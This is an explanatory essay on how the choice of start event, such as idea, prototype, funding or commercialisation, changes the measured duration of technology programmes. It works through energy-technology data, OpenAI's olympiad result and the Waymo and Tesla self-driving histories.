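# Choosing a start date when measuring how long an AI programme took

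## Why the beginning of a programme is hard to date

A technology programme is an organised effort, with people and money behind it, to reach a stated technical goal. Its duration is the time between two dated events: the start event, which is taken as its beginning, and the end event, which is taken as reaching the goal. People use durations to judge how quickly an organisation worked and to forecast how long the next programme will take.

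The end of a programme is usually easier to date than the beginning, because someone stated the goal beforehand, other people were waiting for it, and they wrote down the day it was reached. The best-studied comparison is in medicine. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) reviewed attempts to measure how long research takes to become a treatment. Most of the studies stopped counting when a drug was licensed, which is easy to find in the records, but they did not generally agree on where to start. No formal event like licensing marks the beginning, and at the time most beginnings look like just another meeting or experiment.

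End events can still be vague. In *An Overview of Innovation*, the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg warn against treating an innovation as if it became available at one precise moment. Their evidence includes four oil-refining processes for which later improvements cut costs faster than the original introduction had. The end is much easier to date for a goal such as winning a chess match against the world champion than for one such as building a useful voice assistant.

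### Six possible start events

At least six events could count as the start of a programme, and they can be years apart: the idea, the first prototype, the official decision, the first funding or team, the first work on the design that succeeded, and the public announcement.

The idea for a programme comes first and is the hardest part to date. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn explained why in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using the discovery of oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he took it for ordinary air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time thought burning bodies gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas. Kuhn said only that the discovery did not happen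 before 1774 and had happened by 1777 or shortly afterwards. He argued that any date within those limits is arbitrary because a discoverer has to recognise both that something exists and what it is. The idea for a machine probably forms in a similar way, with one person suggesting it loosely and another working out what it would require. Three years of uncertainty matters little when a programme took forty years, but it is half the length of a programme that took six.

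A first prototype is a useful starting point because it can be dated to a particular day. But counting from it leaves out the work that went into making it, and under a loose enough definition almost any early device qualifies. Hanney and colleagues dealt with the second problem by adding a condition about intention. For a medicine, they counted from the day chemists first synthesised it, provided that they made it with the eventual use in mind. Without that condition, the count could start from a compound made for an unrelated project, before anyone had thought of the programme being measured.

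Official decisions are better documented. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) measure overruns on large construction projects from the formal decision to build, meaning approval by a parliament, a government authority or a board of directors. They admit in a footnote that the real decision often comes much earlier and that the project may already have passed the point of no return by the time of formal approval. An organisation can also shorten the measured time by moving work ahead of approval. *Types of Time-To-Market*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, describes a company that halved the time from project approval to sale by expanding the work it did before approval, but had saved no time once that earlier work was counted.

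The date of the first funding or the first team is closest to the definition of a programme, since a programme needs people and money. It also tends to leave records. Hanney and colleagues preferred the date on which researchers submitted their proposal to a funder, and used the start of data collection if they could not obtain the proposal. Dating a programme this way can miss work that began as a side project, because two people working in their spare time without a budget may do a good deal before anyone calls them a team.

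Historians can identify only in hindsight when work began on the design that succeeded. At the time, it was one of several designs, and counting from that date leaves out work on the others.

A public announcement is the easiest event to find but often the least informative, because the organisation picks the day. Published records generally lag behind the work. Hanney and colleagues traced the development of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, and found that the paper on its mid-stage human trial came out after the final-stage trials had begun. Their source for the animal tests was a later patent lawsuit. An outsider who dated each step by its first public mention would have placed it too late.

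A recent AI result had several of these candidate starts. On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced the statement. In a later podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that the last push had taken a couple of months and that the ideas had started coming together perhaps six months earlier. His interviewer remembered seeing the olympiad goal on the slides of OpenAI's 2021 pitch to her firm.

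Another candidate falls between those dates. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a program that had proved two problems adapted from the olympiad, in the hope of encouraging research towards winning the contest. It appeared almost three and a half years before the gold-medal result. But the 2022 program wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, whereas the 2025 model wrote in ordinary mathematical prose, and different people led the two efforts. Whether they belong to one programme is a matter of judgement. Depending on the answer, the work took anything from two months to about four years. Even the two-month effort relied on earlier work by colleagues, who had trained the models that Wei's core team of three built on.

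### One invented programme, three durations

This example is invented so that every date in it is certain. A company forms its first team in 2010. In 2014 the team gives up on making one difficult component and adopts a version from a supplier, an outside organisation that provides something the programme would otherwise have to develop. Progress stalls, and nobody works on the programme during 2016. At the start of 2017 the company begins again in-house with a new design, and it reaches the goal at the start of 2023.

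| Start event | Start date | Time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The company forms its first team | 2010 | 13 years |
| The team adopts the supplier's component | 2014 | 9 years |
| The company restarts in-house | 2017 | 6 years |

The attempt that began in 2010 was a false start because the company abandoned it before reaching the goal. The new attempt in 2017 was a restart. The programme's length can be measured in three ways. The total clock runs from the first attempt to the end event, including false starts and pauses, and gives 13 years. The active clock excludes only the pauses, in this case 2016, and gives 12. The last-restart clock runs from the beginning of the attempt that succeeded and gives 6. The nine-year figure is none of these. It would be worth quoting only if the supplier's component survived into the version that worked, and even then it would leave out four years of the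 company's own effort.

Resetting the start date after each failure makes a programme look quicker, even when the failure delayed it. Suppose the 2017 attempt had also failed, and the company had started again in 2022 and succeeded in 2025. The programme would have taken 15 years instead of 13, but its duration measured from the last restart would have fallen from six years to three.

The opposite error is to count every earlier attempt, which can add work that was not part of the programme. Perhaps the 2010 team was working on a different product, and the 2017 team took nothing from it except some test equipment. The 2010 team would then be a predecessor, an earlier effort whose people, methods, data or equipment a programme inherits, and 13 years would overstate how long the company spent on this goal. It is also unclear how far back to count. Kline and Rosenberg point out that almost any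 modern design depends on accumulated knowledge of subjects such as mechanics and thermodynamics, so a rule that counted everything inherited would put the start of most programmes centuries ago.

They also give a real case in which an early start date would mislead. Scientists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War. Natural rubber stayed cheap between the wars, so there was little commercial reason to develop a substitute until the Second World War cut off supplies. Counting from the research would suggest a quarter of a century or more of slow development, but for much of that time the work was neglected, which Kline and Rosenberg consider sensible.

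Real programmes can invite either error, as with self-driving cars, where companies inherited earlier teams' work, and GPT-5, which OpenAI reached after false starts.

### Why a forecaster needs one rule

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. Bent Flyvbjerg describes the method in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster works out the distribution of outcomes among comparable past projects and places the new project within it, rather than trying to predict the particular events that might delay it. The method grew out of work on biased judgement by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), it stops decision makers from relying on the similar projects they recall most easily, which are typically the successful ones. Dating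 each programme from its last restart brings back some of that bias, because it leaves the programme's failed attempts out of the class.

The durations in a reference class also have to be comparable. If a forecaster counts five programmes from the first attempt and five from the last restart, part of the spread in their durations comes from the choice of start date. Medical research has had this problem for years. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found 23 papers that estimated the delay between research and its use, but could compare few of them. Three well-known estimates all came to 17 years, even though they measured different parts of the process.

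Builders of reference classes for construction have been stricter about start dates. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) measures every project's planned and actual durations from the date it moved up to Category C, a stage in the official planning procedure. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) uses the decision to build for every project. A forecaster can use these results even if neither event is the true beginning, as long as the new project's duration is measured from the same event as the reference class.

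Retrospective forecasting means testing a forecast, or a method of forecasting, against events that have already happened. Muehlhauser (2016) did some of the groundwork for AI by finding the original texts of early predictions and reading them in context. Some of those predictions give a year, so testing them requires no start date. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines, would come in 1978. But in 1959 he had given a duration, estimating that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, which is between 13 and 30 years. If the count runs from his report, the window closed in 1989 and he was wrong. If it runs from the first serious project to build such a brain, a tester has to date that project before judging the forecast. Any rule of the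 form "programmes like this take about ten years" has the same problem, and a tester who may pick each start date after seeing the result can make such a rule pass almost any test.

### Three questions that need different start dates

Using one rule for all cases still allows different rules for different purposes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend this point against two critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who wanted to measure cost overruns from the budget when contracts were signed instead of the earlier budget when the decision to build was made. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the contract budget is the right baseline, or recorded point of comparison, for judging contractors. But they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had good information, and only the budget those people saw can show that. With durations, three questions are easy to confuse.

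A measure of how long the technology took should start with the first serious attempt by anyone. In the invented programme, that is 2010 only if no other organisation had tried before. The history should also include the supplier's years of development before 2014.

If the 2010 team was pursuing the same goal, this organisation took 13 years in total, or 12 excluding the pause. Both figures include the time spent on the failed design, which the company chose and paid for, but not the supplier's earlier work, because the company bought the result.

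Forecasters often want to know how long a new entrant would take, and the past programme gives only indirect evidence. The six years from the restart are the closest estimate, but they could be too long or too short. A newcomer in 2023 knows that the goal is reachable and may be able to buy the difficult component on the first day, which should save time. But the 2017 team could draw on what the company had learned since 2010, and a newcomer can use those lessons only if someone published them or the people who learned them are willing to change employers.

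The race for a COVID-19 vaccine shows how large that advantage can be. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford aimed to have a vaccine ready by that autumn. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) point out in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* that Gilbert's discovery research began well before January. Her team had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had developed a vaccine platform that it could adapt to a new disease. A count from January gives a fair idea of how fast a laboratory with such a platform could hope to move, but a laboratory without one would have had to build or borrow it first.

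## How much the choice of start event changes a duration

Researchers have dated several possible start events for the same energy technology, so their data show how a duration changes when only the start moves. The fullest set of dates is in Bento and Wilson's *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (2016). They wanted to measure the formative phase, the early period when people test, improve and first sell a new technology, before its market starts to grow quickly. Their sixteen cases range from eighteenth-century stationary steam engines to mobile phones and compact fluorescent lamps.

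Many organisations contributed to each of these technologies, so the dates show how long a technology took rather than how long any one programme took. But moving the start date changes the duration in the same way for both.

### Three start events and a preferred one

Bento and Wilson collected dates for three start events. First embodiment is the first significant prototype or demonstration. First commercial application is the first use of the technology outside a laboratory or the start of its production. First sequential commercialisation is the first commercial application that led to a continuing series of products. For cars, they chose a steam vehicle built by Bollé in 1873, a Benz car in 1885 and the start of continuing sales by Benz in 1888.

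Even one event can have several dates. The study's dates for first commercial application come from both published lists of innovations and its own research, and the two sources differ by 10 years for steam locomotives and 22 years for bicycles. The study also lists a date of invention for each technology, for reference. For the mobile phone, this is the date of a 1973 patent, 27 years after the telephone in a car that the study counts as the first embodiment.

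They tried five kinds of end event as well:

- the technology reaches 10% of its eventual total, in units or in capacity
- its largest unit reaches 10% of the eventual maximum size
- the number of firms making it peaks or falls sharply
- its cost falls faster than in any other year
- 2.5% of potential users have adopted it

The last threshold comes from Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which "innovators" are the first 2.5% of adopters. The dates of the end events varied more than those of the start events, ranging from 1727 to 1880 for stationary steam engines.

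To compare technologies, Bento and Wilson needed a single start event and a single end event, which they chose using three criteria. Each event had to match a process that earlier research had identified as part of the formative phase, have dates available for most of the technologies, and be consistent with the other indicators rather than an outlier. They judged that first sequential commercialisation and 2.5% adoption met these criteria best.

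The availability of dates did little to settle the choice of start event. First sequential commercialisation lacks a date for one technology, but so does first commercial application when the lists are combined with the paper's own research. Consistency shows only that an event's dates agree with those of the other candidates, which could all be too late. The remaining criterion is the match with theory, which depends on the purpose of the study. Repeated production is a sensible start for studying how a market forms, but a poor one for studying how long engineers took to make something work, because they had mostly done so by then.

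The sixteen technologies took an average of 22 years from the preferred start event to the preferred end event. Durations ranged from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, to 85 years for the stationary steam engine. Bento and Wilson also measured each technology from its earliest start event to its latest end event, and the average was 75 years.

### Moving only the start

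The difference between 22 and 75 years overstates the effect of the start date, because the two figures also use different end dates. In the table below, every duration ends at 2.5% adoption. The durations are newly calculated from the dates in the appendices to Bento and Wilson's paper, and cover the twelve technologies that have all three dates. Bicycles, natural gas power and jet aircraft are left out because they have no date for first embodiment. Fluid catalytic cracking is left out because it has no date for either preferred event, although the published average counts it as four years.

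| Technology | First embodiment | First sequential commercialisation | 2.5% adoption | Years from first embodiment | Years from sequential commercialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1887 | 1977 | 1992 | 105 | 15 |
| Electric bicycles | 1891 | 1970 | 2005 | 114 | 35 |
| Steamships | 1776 | 1811 | 1830 | 54 | 19 |
| Mobile phones | 1946 | 1979 | 1993 | 47 | 14 |
| Coal power | 1878 | 1908 | 1917 | 39 | 9 |
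| Steam locomotives | 1804 | 1825 | 1846 | 42 | 21 |
| Cars | 1873 | 1888 | 1911 | 38 | 23 |
| Motorcycles | 1885 | 1900 | 1921 | 36 | 21 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 1973 | 1980 | 2000 | 27 | 20 |
| Stationary steam engines | 1712 | 1717 | 1802 | 90 | 85 |
| Washing machines | 1904 | 1908 | 1923 | 19 | 15 |
| Nuclear power | 1951 | 1954 | 1967 | 16 | 13 |
| **Mean** | | | | **52** | **24** |

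Counting from the first embodiment roughly doubles the mean duration, from 24 years to 52. The median also roughly doubles, from 19.5 years to 40.5, so a few extreme cases don't explain the whole effect. Without wind power and electric bicycles, the two technologies whose start dates move the most, the mean still rises from 24 years to 41.

Bento and Wilson dated first commercial application through their own research for eleven of the twelve technologies. Those eleven took an average of 36 years from that date, compared with 47 years from first embodiment and 23 from first sequential commercialisation.

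The choice of start date accounts for nearly half of the difference between the short and long estimates. For these twelve technologies, the average time from earliest start to latest end is 83 years, 59 more than the average between the preferred events. Moving the start earlier adds 28 of the extra 59 years, and moving the end later adds the other 31.

Bento and Wilson also cite a larger study by Agarwal and Bayus of 30 product innovations in the United States. On average, these took 30 years from invention to commercialisation and another 14 before sales took off. The average time to sales take-off was therefore 44 years counted from invention, or 14 counted from commercialisation.

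### Why wind power and electric bicycles differ so much

The effect of the start date varies widely between technologies. Using the earlier date adds 90 years to the duration for wind power but only three for nuclear power, and the median increase is 18 years. Wind power and electric bicycles together account for half of all the years added.

Wind power had early devices followed by decades without sustained production. The first wind turbine in the data dates from 1887, and the Danish inventor Poul la Cour put one to use in 1891. Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, the technical report behind their later paper, explain that wind power had only isolated applications until Danish manufacturers began selling modern turbines in the 1970s. Their count from 1977 measures how long those turbines took to reach a small share of Danish electricity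 generation. Counting from 1887 adds 90 years in which few people were trying to do that.

The electric bicycle has a similar history. Its first embodiment was an electric tricycle that A. L. Ryker built in 1891, and its first sequential commercialisation came in China in 1970. Chinese sales became significant only in the late 1990s, so even a start event that requires continuing production can come decades before most of the growth.

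The duration for nuclear power changes so little partly because one power station counts as two of its start events. Bento and Wilson treat the Soviet plant at Obninsk, which opened in 1954, as both the first commercial application and the first sequential commercialisation. The first embodiment, an experimental reactor in Idaho, came only three years earlier. The appendix lists the number of units behind each first sequential commercialisation, which ranges from a single power station to 100,000 lamps. The event is easier to recognise for lamps than for power stations, because a series of power stations begins with one plant and nobody can be sure that others will follow.

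Neither figure for wind power measures the engineering effort. As with synthetic rubber, the longer count includes decades of little activity, while the shorter one leaves out the development before 1977.

### Why a correlation of 0.93 is not enough

Bento and Wilson support their preferred start event by reporting that its dates correlate strongly with the average of the other two, at 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Despite this correlation, the choice of start event makes a difference, for two reasons.

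A constant gap between two sets of dates does not affect their correlation. If every technology had gone into continuing production exactly 50 years after its first prototype, the two sets would correlate perfectly, but the choice of start date would change each duration by 50 years.

Steam engines also come first and compact fluorescent lamps last on either measure. The dates range from 1712 to 1980, so a difference of 20 or 30 years barely changes their order, but it can double or triple a duration.

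For the twelve technologies in the table, the years of first embodiment and of first sequential commercialisation correlate at about 0.94, but the two sets of durations correlate at only about 0.50. Durations by one measure therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in durations by the other.

Some comparisons between technologies depend on the start event. Wind power and washing machines both took 15 years from first sequential commercialisation, but from first embodiment wind power took 105 years and washing machines took 19. Coal power took less time than nuclear power from first sequential commercialisation (9 years against 13), but much longer from first embodiment (39 years against 16).

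### A finding that depends on the start event

The choice of start event can also affect conclusions about why some technologies take longer than others. Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018), in *Time to get ready*, call identifying a clear start point "problematic". They note that other researchers have used the date of invention, the start of development or the first commercialisation. They kept first sequential commercialisation as the start and 2.5% adoption as the end, dropped fluid catalytic cracking, and analysed the remaining fifteen technologies with a hazard model. The model estimates how a characteristic such as price changes the chance that a technology still in its formative phase will finish it in a given year.

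One of Bento and colleagues' main results was that substitutes finish sooner. A substitute replaces an existing technology in an existing market, so it does not have to wait for new infrastructure or habits. They put wind power, electric bicycles, nuclear power and compact fluorescent lamps in this group. In the table above, these four took an average of 21 years from first sequential commercialisation, compared with 26 for the other eight. But measured from first embodiment, the substitutes took longer, with an average of 66 years compared with 46 for the rest.

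This is a simple comparison of averages in a small sample, not a rerun of the hazard model, and wind power and electric bicycles cause the reversal. The later start is defensible because a wind turbine can replace another source of electricity only if there is a grid to carry its output. The years before widespread grids therefore provide little evidence of how quickly substitutes spread. But the result then applies only to the time from steady production to early adoption, and gives no reason to expect a substitute to go from prototype to market more quickly.

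The 2018 study also has some evidence on how long a newcomer would take. Bento and colleagues compared the first markets for each technology with regions that adopted it later and could learn from the pioneers. They expected formative phases to be shorter in the later regions, but found no clear difference between the first markets and the next group, and only weak signs of a quicker phase in the last regions to adopt. They lacked estimates of the potential market in every region, so for this comparison they used a different end event, 10% of the eventual number of units. The durations are therefore not directly comparable with the 22-year average.

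### What the preferred start event leaves out

Bento and Wilson say the main drawback of first sequential commercialisation is that it ignores earlier development and experimentation. In their 2014 report, they acknowledge that it may therefore date the start too late. First embodiment may instead date the start too early. According to Bento and Wilson, a few demonstration units can leave many technical problems unsolved, and it is unclear whether they are enough to set off the rest of the process.

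The omission affects how Bento and Wilson explain the fastest cases. They attribute the short formative phases of nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking to conditions around the Second World War, when military customers cared little about price and companies shared their intellectual property. But they count nuclear power from 1954 and jet aircraft from 1952, with the Comet airliner, which leaves out most of the wartime work. Jet aircraft took 7 years to reach 2.5% adoption from the Comet, but 20 years from the first jet flight in 1939. The war may well have sped up both technologies, but the short durations are weak evidence that it did, because they would look short even if the earlier work had been slow.

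A late start event can also leave a technology with no duration to measure. Bento and Wilson prefer to date the start of a technology's formative phase from when industrial-scale systems are first sold in a continuing series. By 2016, carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and buries it, had been through years of research and demonstration, but no one had yet sold it in this way. They therefore thought it arguable whether its formative phase had begun.

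Some of their end events cannot be dated while a technology is still spreading, because nobody can identify the year in which it reached 10% of its eventual total until that total is known. The 2.5% threshold is more practical because an analyst can estimate the potential market in advance, although the answer then depends on that estimate. Bento and Wilson warn that their measurements cannot be used to analyse the prospects of new technologies. Every technology in their sample succeeded, which biases the durations, and they recommend studying failures as well.

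### A second study that dates invention differently

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured a longer period, from invention (which they generally dated to the first laboratory test) to the year use reached 20% of its peak. The median for their thirteen technologies was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car.

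The data also include the date each technology reached the market, which allows another test of how much the start date matters. The median time from market introduction to the same end event was 18 years, a little over half the median from invention. Solar power in Germany took 55 years from the first practical silicon cell but 18 from market introduction. Video recorders took 27 years from invention and 8 from market introduction.

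Most of the difference between the two studies' figures for cars comes from the end event. Gross and colleagues report 69 years for the American market, while Bento and Wilson's preferred measure gives 23. The start dates, 1885 and 1888, account for only three years of the difference. The other 43 arise because Gross and colleagues stop counting when the number of cars passes 20% of its peak. The number of cars in the United States kept growing until 2014, the last year in the data, and did not pass 20% of that year's total until 1954. Gross and colleagues were surprised by the result and explain it partly by the growth of population and incomes. They also warn that their threshold tends to give shorter durations for products that have not yet reached their peak. LED lamps had not reached the threshold, so the 24 years listed for them run to the end of the data.

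For other technologies, the start dates differ much more. The two studies give different dates for all five technologies they share, even though "first embodiment" and "invention" both refer to an early working device.

| Technology | First embodiment, Bento and Wilson | Invention, Gross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1887 | 1957 |
| Mobile phones | 1946 | 1970 |
| Cars | 1873 | 1885 |
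| Nuclear power | 1951 | 1941 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 1973 | 1976 |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the technology. Bento and Wilson count a steam-powered car and a telephone fixed in a vehicle, while Gross and colleagues start only with a combustion engine and the mobile telephone system that Bell Labs presented around 1970.

The rest comes from how strictly the researchers applied their own definition. Gross and colleagues date nuclear power from a report in which the MAUD Committee, a British wartime body, proposed using uranium as a source of power. The first laboratory test came later. If Bento and Wilson had started from that report, nuclear power would have taken 26 years to reach 2.5% adoption instead of 13 or 16. To make two studies comparable, researchers therefore need to agree on which device or document meets the definition of the start event, as well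 as on the definition itself.

Wind power has the largest gap, at 70 years. Gross and colleagues start with a turbine that the engineer Johannes Juul completed at Gedser in Denmark in 1957. Bento and Wilson's appendix includes the same turbine, but as the design that later became dominant. Counting from Gedser to their 2.5% threshold gives 35 years, a third duration alongside 105 and 15. Gross and colleagues chose the Gedser turbine because its three-blade layout was effectively the prototype for those that manufacturers produced during the oil crises of the 1970s. NASA also had it refurbished in 1975 to take measurements for the American wind programme.

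## Work inherited from predecessors and bought from suppliers

The manufacturers who copied the layout of Juul's turbine did not have to work it out themselves. Many programmes get a similar head start from a predecessor, or buy part of what they need from a supplier. Anyone measuring how long these programmes took has to decide whether to count the years other people spent. Self-driving cars are a useful test because two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, now carry passengers with nobody supervising in the car, but began differently. Waymo grew out of a Google project that hired engineers from earlier research teams, while Tesla started with driver assistance from a supplier.

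### From a van in Bavaria to taxis in Phoenix

In the early 1980s Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, led a team that fitted a five-ton Mercedes van with cameras and computers to control its steering, throttle and brakes. The van first drove itself in 1986. In 1995 one of the team's later cars drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, but averaged only about 9 kilometres between resets.

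American work on automated road driving faded after a successful demonstration in 1997, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* by Urmson, one of the leading engineers on Google's project. Research money went to military vehicles instead, and carmakers slowly brought driver assistance to market. Interest revived in 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along the 150-mile course. Several finished the next year's race, which Stanford University won. DARPA then held the Urban Challenge in 2007 on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six completed the 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry, Boss, came first.

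Google started its own project in early 2009. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) recounts that Google's founders challenged the first engineers to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, and that the team finished the last one in 2010. The project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, in December 2016. Waymo opened its fully driverless rides in the Phoenix area to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

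| Start event | Date | Time to the public service of October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van drives itself | 1986 | about 34 years |
| First DARPA race | March 2004 | 16½ years |
| Urban Challenge | November 2007 | 13 years |
| Google starts its project | early 2009 | nearly 12 years |
| Waymo becomes a separate company | December 2016 | nearly 4 years |

The 2016 date is the easiest to reject. When Waymo (2016) announced the new company, it described nearly eight years of its own work, and X, the Google laboratory that had housed the project, called Waymo one of its "graduates". The same programme continued under a new name, so counting from 2016 would leave out about two-thirds of the time it took.

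### What Google inherited and what it had to build

Much of Google's team came from the DARPA races. Google's October 2010 announcement, quoted in Metasurfing (2010), named three engineers from the races. Chris Urmson had been technical leader of the team that won in 2007, Mike Montemerlo had led the software work for the 2005 winner, and Anthony Levandowski had built a self-driving motorcycle. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university in a team of roughly fifteen, including the project's head, Sebastian Thrun, who had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Stanford.

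Google's cars also used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss. The most important was lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Teams in the earlier desert races had used lidars that scanned a single plane. For the Urban Challenge, Velodyne supplied a spinning lidar with 64 laser emitters, which took more than a million measurements a second. Google's cars had a spinning lidar on the roof too.

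Some of the methods also came from the races. Several successful teams in the desert had combined maps and aerial images with what their vehicles sensed as they drove, then a new idea. Stanford's vehicle had used machine learning to recognise rough ground and slow down. Urmson writes that Google's technology built on many of these themes.

The maps were new. Google collected them with cars driven by people, according to the part of its announcement quoted in Memex's *What Google’s driving at*. A few years later, it was mapping whole cities. The team also added a video camera and new software to detect traffic signals and pedestrians.

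Reliability took much longer. By October 2010 Google's cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without human intervention and over 140,000 with only slight help, but the public service was still ten years away. Waymo concluded from the early routes that the real challenge was scaling up to millions of safe rides, and no DARPA team had attempted anything comparable.

The connection to Dickmanns is much weaker. Urmson credits him as a pioneer but names no person or equipment that came to Google from Munich. Dickmanns's cars also relied mainly on cameras, while Google combined cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps. Someone tracing the project back through its people might prefer to start in 1984, when Carnegie Mellon began researching computer-controlled vehicles. Even a historian who wants to count all inherited work therefore has to choose which predecessors to include.

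### Tesla and its supplier

Tesla began selling cars with driver assistance in 2014, using a camera-based system from the Israeli company Mobileye. The two companies stopped working together in 2016, and Tesla started putting its own system in new cars. It later replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Tesla released that version widely to customers in early 2024, though drivers still had to supervise it.

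Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It had about ten cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. If the goal is to carry passengers with nobody supervising in the car, the opening was not yet the end event.

Tesla reached that goal on 22 January 2026, when it gave its first passenger rides without a monitor, in what its head of AI called "a few" of its cars (Bloomberg, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, had repeatedly promised such rides by the end of 2025. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August.

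The service then spread, opening in Fort Worth on 2 November. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news item, listed seven cities where Tesla's taxis then had no safety staff on board: Austin, Dallas, Houston and Fort Worth in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) adds San Antonio, from 9 November. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers. Some of the taxis in Austin and Dallas are now Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

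| Start event | Date | Time to the first unsupervised rides, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance with Mobileye's system | 2014 | 11 to 12 years |
| Tesla's own driver-assistance system | 2016 | 9 to 10 years |
| Neural-network driving reaches customers | early 2024 | about 2 years |
| Taxi service with safety monitors | June 2025 | 7 months |

None of these figures includes the time Mobileye spent developing its system before 2014. The two-year figure also leaves out Tesla's work on the neural-network version before its release.

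A recent comparison between Tesla and Waymo depends heavily on the start date. In December 2026 Tesla said that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Waymo took ten years to reach that distance and concludes that Tesla's initial growth appears to be substantially faster. But this counts Waymo's time from the start of the Google project and Tesla's from the launch of its taxi service, a year and a half before the announcement. Counting from its first driver-assistance system, Tesla took about twelve years. Kothari adds that the 10 million miles may include supervised rides and earlier testing. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, says that Tesla had reported only 1 million unsupervised miles by early September.

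### The case for counting inherited work and the case against

The main reason to count inherited work is that the capability would not exist without it. Urmson recalled that in 2003 most roboticists considered DARPA's desert race "too hard". Six years later, Google could hire people who had won such races and equip its cars with a kind of sensor those people had already tested. Starting the history in 2009 makes it look as though a small team went from nothing to 1,000 miles of unaided driving in less than two years. Anyone who used that figure to estimate how long a comparable technology takes to invent would be far too optimistic.

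The main reason to leave out inherited work is that the organisation did not spend that time. Google had no project to speed up or slow down in 1986 and was not responsible for the loss of interest after 1997, but a 34-year duration would include those years in Google's time. Counting every predecessor's work would move the start back further. Urmson's history begins with General Motors' vision of an automated road at the 1939 World's Fair, and starting there would make the duration 81 years.

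As in the invented programme, each question needs its own start date. A measure of how long the technology took should include the DARPA races and probably the work of the 1980s, while a measure of how long Google and Waymo took should start in 2009. Neither figure is enough to determine how long a new entrant would need.

### Testing a repeat-or-buy rule

One working rule is to count earlier work if a new entrant would have to repeat it, and to leave it out if the entrant could buy the result or read how to do it.

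The rule works well for equipment and published methods. Dickmanns and the DARPA teams described their work in books and papers, and Velodyne's lidar was for sale. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* describes "gigantic leaps with off-the-shelf components" in its account of progress since the races. Under this rule, none of the earlier work needs to be counted, and the programme took nearly 12 years from 2009.

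The rule is harder to apply to people, because there may not be enough experienced engineers to hire. Google hired leading members of both winning teams, so a rival that started a year later would have had fewer to choose from. If that rival had to train its own engineers through something like the DARPA programme, the rule would move the start back to 2003 and raise the duration to about 17 years. A careful estimate for a new entrant would therefore be 12 to 17 years, where the lower figure assumes the entrant can hire as well as Google did.

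The answer also depends on when the entrant starts. Google had to write its own software to detect pedestrians, but a company starting today could buy a system that does so. If the rule always used today's market, the measured duration of Google's programme would shrink as more components came on sale, even though its history had not changed. The best way to avoid this is to judge past programmes by what they could buy when they began, and to use today's market only for forecasts.

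A supplier can also stop supplying, as Tesla's history shows. In 2014 any carmaker could approach Mobileye for a driver-assistance system, so the rule leaves out Mobileye's earlier development. After the split, Tesla had to develop a replacement, repeating work it had once bought. A forecaster who assumes that an entrant can buy a component is also assuming that the supplier will keep selling it on acceptable terms.

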